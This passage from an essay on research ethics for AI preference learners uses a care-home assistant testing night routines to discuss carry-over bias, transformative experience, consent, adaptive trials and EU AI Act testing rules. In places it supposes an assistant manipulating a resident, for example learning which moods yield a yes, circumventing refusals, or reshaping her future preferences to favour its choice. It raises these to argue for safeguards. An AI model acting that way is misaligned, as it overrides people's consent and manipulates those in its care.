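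| A scores 2 lower after B | 5, then 7 | 7, then 3 | 3 |

An effect that is the same in both orders cancels out, but one that follows only B makes B look better than it is. The bias shows up in the sum of each group's ratings. The two sums match in the first two rows but are 12 and 10 in the last. Using only the first week's ratings would give the right answer in every row, but it would discard half the data.

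Researchers used to test for unequal carry-over and discard the second period's data if they found it. Penn State's *15.2*, a later page of the course, advises against this because the two-step analysis produces too many false alarms. It instead recommends a long washout or a design that can separate carry-over from the treatments' direct effects.

The PISCES crossover trial was designed to measure patients' preferences between two cancer drugs. According to CancerNetwork's *PISCES*, 169 people with advanced kidney cancer were to take pazopanib and sunitinib for ten weeks each, in random order and two weeks apart. They then said which drug they preferred. Of the 114 people in the main analysis, 70 per cent chose pazopanib, 22 per cent chose sunitinib and 8 per cent had no preference.

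The order also mattered: 54 per cent preferred the drug they took first and 38 per cent the one they took second. Among people who took sunitinib first, 62 per cent preferred pazopanib and 32 per cent preferred sunitinib. If the two groups were about equal in size, the split was roughly 78 to 12 among people who took pazopanib first. Both groups therefore favoured pazopanib, but by a larger margin when they took it first. These figures do not explain why more people preferred the first drug. Side effects may have carried over from the first drug, or patients may have blamed the second for a cancer that was getting worse.

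The results also leave out people who never got to compare the drugs. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *A randomized double-blind cross-over patient preference study of pazopanib vs. sunitinib* (2016) records that 17 patients dropped out because of side effects while taking their first drug, ten on pazopanib and seven on sunitinib.

A washout can't remove a permanent change. Penn State's examples are a drug that damages the liver and a test that teaches people something. A permanent change can also make the order effect disappear. If a week on B permanently made residents prefer quiet nights, everyone would prefer B at the end, whichever routine came first. Because the two groups would agree, the assistant might conclude that the test hadn't changed anyone. To detect the change, the home would need a third group that stayed on A throughout. Even that comparison would not show whether B had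 taught residents something or changed what they wanted.

### Which self's preference should count?

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences both teach a person what they are like and change her preferences. Her main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, is having a first child. Under decision theory, people should compare the values of the possible outcomes. But the value of becoming a parent depends largely on what it is like, which Paul says nobody can know beforehand. Parenthood may also change a person's deepest preferences, so even someone who could predict how she will feel would not know whether to use her present preferences or her future ones. Paul (2015) concludes in *Transformative Choice* that nobody can rationally make the choice based on what she thinks parenthood would be like for her.

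Elizabeth Harman replies that people can learn a good deal in advance, for instance by raising a much younger sibling. Paul answers that such a person has already had the transformative experience. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw, and it seems rational to look. Paul accepts that people can choose on such evidence, but says they are then relying on other people's values and not choosing authentically.

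That last objection matters less to a care home than to a prospective parent. If most residents at another home came to like B, the assistant has good reason to expect that this resident might too, but it doesn't follow that the assistant should make her into someone who likes B.

Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* reformulates decision theory to meet Paul's challenges. In later work he proposes giving weights to a person's past, present and future selves and choosing the option with the best weighted total. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on this idea to argue against AI systems that hold people to their current values.

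Suppose the resident's present self scores B at −2 compared with A, and her future self would score it at 1. If the present self gets weight w and the future self gets the rest, B is better when

(1 − w) × 1 > 2w

which means that w must be below one-third. The theory doesn't fix w, and it assumes that one point means the same to both selves. Paul objects that it treats a future self like another person.

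The formula also gives the assistant a reason to intensify the change. If the assistant could make her future self value B at 10 points, B would win for any w below five-sixths. Weighting her present and future selves is therefore safer when the assistant can predict how she will change but cannot control it.

Rachael Briggs suggests giving priority to the preferences a person has at some point in her life over those she only might have had, without favouring her present ones. This rules out appeals to preferences she never has, but the assistant's choice of routine helps determine which preferences she comes to have.

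Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune. He tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. A resident might tell the nurse to ignore her if she ever says she is happy for nobody to look in. How much weight her request deserves depends on her reason for it. If she expects to sleep badly without the checks, a week on B could show her that she was wrong. If she wants to remain someone who keeps company with the people around her, even at night, sleeping well for a week does not address her reason.

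## What does informed consent require of a preference learner?

A resident who wants company at night may have a good or a bad reason for refusing routine B, but she doesn't need a reason to refuse a test of it. Medical researchers normally experiment on people only with their informed consent. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, review what this involves in medicine. The main elements are each harder to satisfy in the care home:

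| Element | In a medical study | In a test of routine B |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Researchers explain the purpose, procedure, risks and benefits | The home has to mention that a resident might lie undiscovered after a fall |
| Understanding | They use plain language and leave time for questions | Some residents have dementia |
| Voluntariness | Nobody pressures her or pays her so much that she ignores the risks | She depends on the people who are asking |
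| Freedom to withdraw | She can leave at any time without losing care | She can't stop the test while she is asleep |

Enacted queries also raise a problem about understanding, because the home runs the test to find out how a week on B would feel to the resident, which she can't know beforehand. A sensible standard for consent is that she knows what will happen, what could go wrong, and that she may dislike it. If she also had to know how the week would feel, nobody could consent to anything new.

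### When can researchers skip consent?

Sen and colleagues list four conditions under which American research rules have let an ethics board waive consent:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life.
2. The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
4. Where appropriate, they tell people about the study afterwards.

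The current rules keep these conditions and add one about identifiable data, and a study must meet all of them. A comparison of two torch colours might qualify if telling residents about it would change how they reacted. Routine B would fail the first condition because of the falls, and probably the third, since the home can ask its residents. A study doesn't meet the third condition just because asking is slow or many people would refuse.

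A separate American rule, introduced in 1996, allows research without consent in emergencies when the patient can't answer and there is no time to find a relative. Researchers must consult the community beforehand and make the study public. The care home has time to ask, so it could not use this exception either.

### What changes when the odds change?

In a response-adaptive trial, a patient's chance of each treatment depends on when she joins. Legocki, Meurer and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials*, asked 53 people who help plan trials what they thought of adaptive designs. The academic statisticians worried most about consent, and one predicted "a mess", because forms are already long and would have to explain how the chances might change. A consulting statistician preferred to describe the rule for setting the chances once and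 not revise the form when they changed.

These two groups of statisticians gave opposite ratings on five of the survey's six questions about ethical advantages and disadvantages. The groups had only eleven members in total, and the consultants specialised in adaptive designs. About ten of the 53 respondents were also investigators on the project that ran the survey. Only advocates represented patients, so the study shows that experts disagreed in 2011 but doesn't show what patients understand.

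Telling newcomers the current odds also reveals the results so far. Under Thompson sampling, a resident who hears that she has a five-in-six chance of getting routine B is in effect told that B has a five-in-six chance of being better. She may then expect to sleep well and report that she did. The carers would also learn how the routines compare so far, which researchers try to keep from them in trials.

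Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, argues that results persuasive enough to change the odds of receiving each treatment are persuasive enough to share with people, including those already in the trial. Those on the less favoured treatment might then drop out or lose heart, which would bias the comparison. But an algorithm can change the odds on very weak evidence. In the earlier example of Thompson sampling, one recovery and one failure were enough to move them to five in six, and few people would want a doctor to report that as a finding.

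A compromise is to tell everyone the rule and its limits, for instance that each resident's chance of getting B will stay between 20 and 80 per cent and depend on how others have slept. This is honest and reveals little about the results. The home would still have to tell residents about any new danger, such as a sensor that had missed a fall.

Sim also questions the common claim that adaptive odds put the individual patient first, because only the benefit to the group could justify giving some patients the treatment that looks worse. If the evidence is strong enough to require better odds of getting the better treatment, it seems strong enough to require giving that treatment to everyone. He accepts that London's account, which ties the odds to the share of experts who favour each treatment, avoids much of this problem.

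He adds that an adaptive trial may need more participants, so more people in total could get the worse treatment even if their share is smaller. Uneven groups alone would not cause this. To match the precision of 100 patients split evenly, a trial that gives 70% of patients the better treatment needs about 119 patients, of whom about 36 get the worse treatment, compared with 50 in the even split. The total could exceed 50 only if the changing odds added a lot of noise or favoured the worse treatment.

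### Mistaking research for treatment

People in trials often believe that doctors have chosen their treatment to suit them, a belief researchers call the therapeutic misconception. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a study of a psychiatric drug trial about 40 years earlier. Participants could describe random assignment in theory, but one of them, when asked how they would get a treatment, answered "I hope it isn't by chance".

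People who know they are in a study can make a different mistake, therapeutic misestimation, by expecting too much benefit or too little harm. Heynemann and colleagues give the example of a violinist who underestimates the chance that a drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. Doctors can also confuse research with treatment. When doctors at one American centre asked to enrol patients who did not meet a trial's entry criteria, the most common reason they gave was to let the patient benefit.

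Sim thinks adaptive odds make both mistakes more likely. A patient who hears that the trial responds to results may assume it responds to her, when it responds to other patients' results. She may also take favourable odds as proof that her treatment works. He concedes there is little direct evidence for this. Meurer and colleagues argue instead that adaptive trials bring reality closer to what patients believe, because later patients do have a better chance of getting the better treatment.

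Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, rightly warns that weighted odds don't necessarily make a trial better for the patient, and says the consent process must make this clear. But Hey also argues that no patient is better or worse off for the treatment she is assigned while experts are still uncertain. That seems too strong, because a treatment can be probably better while reasonable experts still disagree about it.

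The misconception is more tempting with a preference learner because the assistant often does tailor the routine to the resident. On most nights it might choose what it expects her to like, and on others something informative that it expects her to dislike. She can't tell which kind of night she is having, so the home should tell her that some nights are for learning and how many there will be.

### Randomise first, ask later

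In 1979 Marvin Zelen, the statistician behind the play-the-winner rule, proposed a way to avoid the awkward conversation in which patients are told that chance will decide their treatment. Researchers randomise people before asking for consent. Those assigned to standard care receive it and never hear about the trial. Researchers ask for consent only from those assigned to the new treatment, who may choose standard care instead. In a "double consent" version, researchers tell both groups which treatment they have been assigned and ask them to accept it.

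The design can speed up enrolment, but refusals weaken the comparison. Analysts have to count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who refused, to keep the groups comparable. If 20 per cent refuse the new treatment, the measured difference shrinks to 80 per cent of its true size, and the trial needs about 1.6 times as many people (1/0.8²).

Both American trials of ECMO, the lung treatment for newborns, sought consent only from parents whose babies had been randomly assigned to receive it. The parents of the other babies, one at Michigan and ten at Harvard, were not asked. The Michigan baby and four of the Harvard babies died. The argument for the design was that these babies got the care they would have had without a trial, and that it would be cruel to describe a possibly life-saving treatment to parents and then withhold it from their child at random.

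Critics answered that the babies were still research subjects, and that the parents would obviously have wanted to know. Because nobody told them, they could not object or look for another hospital that offered ECMO. Withholding the information spared the parents distress, but it also protected the trial from their refusals. The design also affects parents who are asked for consent, because a doctor who already knows which treatment the baby was assigned may promote it.

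I think the critics are right about Harvard, where the doctors had strong reasons to suspect that ECMO was better. Researchers in a British trial in the 1990s asked parents for consent before randomising and still enrolled 185 babies, so the secrecy was not essential. Even so, when Claire Snowdon and colleagues later interviewed parents from the British trial, they found that some had not understood that chance decided their baby's treatment.

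Most A/B tests are less open than Zelen's design, since the company tells neither group. A care home that followed Zelen would ask for consent only from the residents randomly assigned to routine B, and would record how the others slept without telling them. That design is easier to defend there than in the Harvard trial, because B may be worse than A and nobody's life depends on getting it. But the home could easily tell everyone, and some residents on A might have liked to try B.

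### Agreeing to tests that nobody has chosen yet

A trial's designers can list its treatments on the consent form, but the designers of an agent that chooses its own tests can't predict exactly which ones it will run, because each choice depends on what the agent has learned so far. The home could ask each resident to approve a bounded set of tests in advance, or ask her before every test.

One clinician in Legocki's study was happy to enrol patients if the adaptations were specified beforehand, but thought it unfair to tell them "we have no idea where we're going with this". This suggests that people can consent in advance only to changes within stated bounds. A resident, for example, can agree to gaps of two to four hours between checks, for at most ten nights, with a sensor that staff have tested, but she can't meaningfully agree to "whatever the assistant finds informative". The bounds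 should also describe things she would notice, since a limit on a number inside the reward model would mean nothing to her.

Her consent to a set of routines is only as good as her consent to the one she would object to most. Suppose a set contains 20 routines, and she has an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to each. The chance that she would accept all of them is about 36 per cent, so if she signs, she has probably agreed to something she would have refused on its own. Using small sets reduces this risk, and so does letting her cross out items.

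Asking every time solves that problem but creates others. Thirty requests in a month are tiring, and people tired of being asked tend to say yes without thinking. She also learns from each request what is coming, which may affect her reaction to it. An assistant that keeps asking can also get a yes by chance alone. If she has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing on any given night, the chance that she agrees at least once in 30 nights is 96 per cent. A refusal should therefore last for a fixed period, and the nurse should decide when to ask again, because the assistant could learn which moods produce a yes.

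The best arrangement is probably for the resident to approve a small set of mild, reversible tests for a few weeks, and for the home to ask her separately about anything outside the set or anything that carries a serious risk. Her consent lapses if the nurse's estimate of the risk rises. The assistant can treat a refusal as evidence about what she wants, since it is also an answer to a hypothetical question. But the assistant must not try to get around the refusal, even if the missing data would be valuable.

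### Bystanders and groups

Sen and colleagues propose guidelines for social challenge studies, which deliberately expose people or communities to a risk such as deception or loss of privacy. They use the term by analogy with medical studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The undisclosed bots on Reddit are one example of a social challenge study. In another, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system to see whether they would catch it.

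Even questions can be a challenge of this kind. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which a survey about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3 per cent. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered an ordinary explanation alongside each theory. A preference learner that asks about frightening or false scenarios should therefore get consent for the questions too, and word them carefully.

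In medical challenge studies, researchers have to consider people who never volunteered, for example by isolating infected participants and telling volunteers about the risk to others. But one person can't consent to a risk on her neighbour's behalf. On the care home's corridor, the neighbour who hears the alarms and the carer who answers them are both bystanders. The home can reduce the harm to them by sending alarms silently to a carer's phone or adding a second carer, and it can also ask for their consent.

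Consent is harder to get when a bot posts publicly, because anyone may read the post and researchers can't know whom to ask. Sen and colleagues recommend ethical oversight before a bot goes live and careful attention to each platform's rules. They also describe how medical researchers explain a study to the community and respond to its concerns, with more effort when the risk is greater. This can improve a study, but it doesn't settle who speaks for a community or what happens to members who disagree.

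Unanimous agreement is an alternative, but it is hard to get. If each of ten residents independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all ten will agree only 35 per cent of the time. A vote is easier, and it is a fair way to choose a permanent routine that everyone has to share. It is less suitable for an experiment, because a seven-to-three vote would make three residents research subjects against their will. Under the Ottawa Statement, a 2012 guideline for trials that randomise whole groups, the person in charge of a group may give permission for a study but may not consent on its members' behalf.

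The home can often design the test to avoid the problem. A carer could keep checking the three residents who refused while the sensor covers the other seven. The corridor would be noisier than under a full version of B, so the assistant would learn slightly less from the test.

### People who cannot consent

Medical challenge studies usually exclude vulnerable people, but a care home that did so would have almost nobody left to study, and would have to give the excluded residents routines it had tested only on healthier people. Research law usually allows some studies with people who can't decide for themselves, under stricter conditions. In England and Wales, the research must concern the condition that impairs them or its treatment, and researchers must be unable to do it as effectively with people who can consent. It must also either offer participants a benefit in proportion to its burdens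 or carry negligible risk. Researchers have to consult someone who knows the participant, and must stop if the participant seems to object.

That last condition is especially useful for a preference learner. A resident with dementia may be unable to weigh the risks of routine B but still able to show that she is frightened. If she calls out for company at night, the home should end her test, whatever she says the next morning. The assistant should not be the one to interpret her behaviour, because it has a use for the data that the rest of the test would produce.

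A relative's opinion is also evidence of the relative's own preferences. A daughter may prefer the nightly checks because they reassure her, so the home should ask her what her mother would have chosen and keep the daughter's own preference separate.

### Testing in real-world conditions under EU law

Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act set explicit consent rules for some tests of high-risk AI systems outside the laboratory, before the systems go on sale or into service. Article 60 originally covered the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment (WilmerHale, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act*, 2024).

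The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. It added Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests of products in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

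The main conditions are set out below, based on the official amendments and on the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

| | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Products and uses | Annex III and Annex I, Section A | Annex I, Section B, in countries that choose to allow it |
| Approval | A national authority approves the plan, and 30 days' silence normally counts as a yes | The company and the authority must agree on a plan |
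| Time limit | Six months, with one possible extension of six | The same |
| Informed consent | Required | Required |
| Protection of people vulnerable through age or disability | Required | Required |
| Outputs that people can reverse and disregard | Required | Not on the list of conditions |

Under both articles, qualified people must oversee the test, and the company is liable for damage under existing law. If there is a serious incident, the company must fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but only if neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people involved.

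Article 61 requires the company to explain the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience, the right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. The company must also record the consent with a date and give the person a copy. The wording has not changed since 2024 (Holistic AI, *Article 61*). The article mentions "inconvenience" but not risk. However, the Act's definition of informed consent covers everything relevant to the decision, which would include the risk of a broken hip.

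A participant who leaves can ask the company to delete her personal data immediately and permanently, though leaving does not affect what has already happened. Article 60 doesn't address whether the company must also retrain a reward model trained on her data. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* explains that consent to a test is separate from consent to the use of personal data, so the company may need to obtain each separately.

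The reversibility condition applies to the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, not to their consequences. A carer can disregard the assistant's plan and open the door, which would probably satisfy Article 60 even though nobody can reverse a fall. Article 60a may leave the condition out because some products act too fast for it. For example, a car may hit something before anyone can disregard its braking decision. Mistakes in these tests are the hardest to undo, so the countries that allow them will need other safeguards. The Act requires a high level of protection but leaves most of the details to those countries.

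Many preference learners would fall outside these articles. Planning night routines is probably not a high-risk use in itself, although a bed sensor that counts as a medical device might bring the assistant under Article 60. An ordinary chatbot is not on the high-risk list. The consent rules stop applying once a system is on the market, so they don't cover an agent that keeps testing its customers for years. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. Until then, a company can avoid the Act's consent rules by selling its system without testing it first, though other laws would still apply.

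### Do terms of service count as consent?

Companies that test their products on customers usually rely for consent on the terms people accept when they sign up. According to the report on Facebook's emotion experiment, users gave informed consent by agreeing to the company's data policy. However, Facebook did not add research to the uses listed in that policy until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

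There is a reasonable case for treating acceptance of the terms of service as consent. People know that websites change and don't expect a separate consent form for each new button. Most tests are harmless, and a company could make the same changes without testing them. Asking for consent every time would also distort the results, because volunteers differ from other users. The lonely or dependent users whom a flattering chatbot might harm may be the least likely to join a trial. If so, they would first use the new version after its release.

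Accepting terms of service satisfies hardly any of the elements of informed consent. The terms don't describe the particular test, and few people read them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and about 98 per cent missed the clause. Withdrawing is also difficult, because anyone who objects to a test normally has to stop using the service. The AI Act, by contrast, requires that consent be specific to a particular test and that people be able to leave without any detriment.

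Terms of service can tell users that a company runs tests, and that seems enough for trivial changes. But they don't amount to informed consent, and a company shouldn't rely on them for a test that could harm someone. It could let users turn off experiments without closing their accounts, and ask for separate consent before riskier tests. To reduce volunteer bias, it could start with people who opt in, then gradually extend the test to users who have had clear notice and a chance to refuse. OpenAI's plan for an opt-in phase before some updates suggests that at least the opt-in step is feasible.
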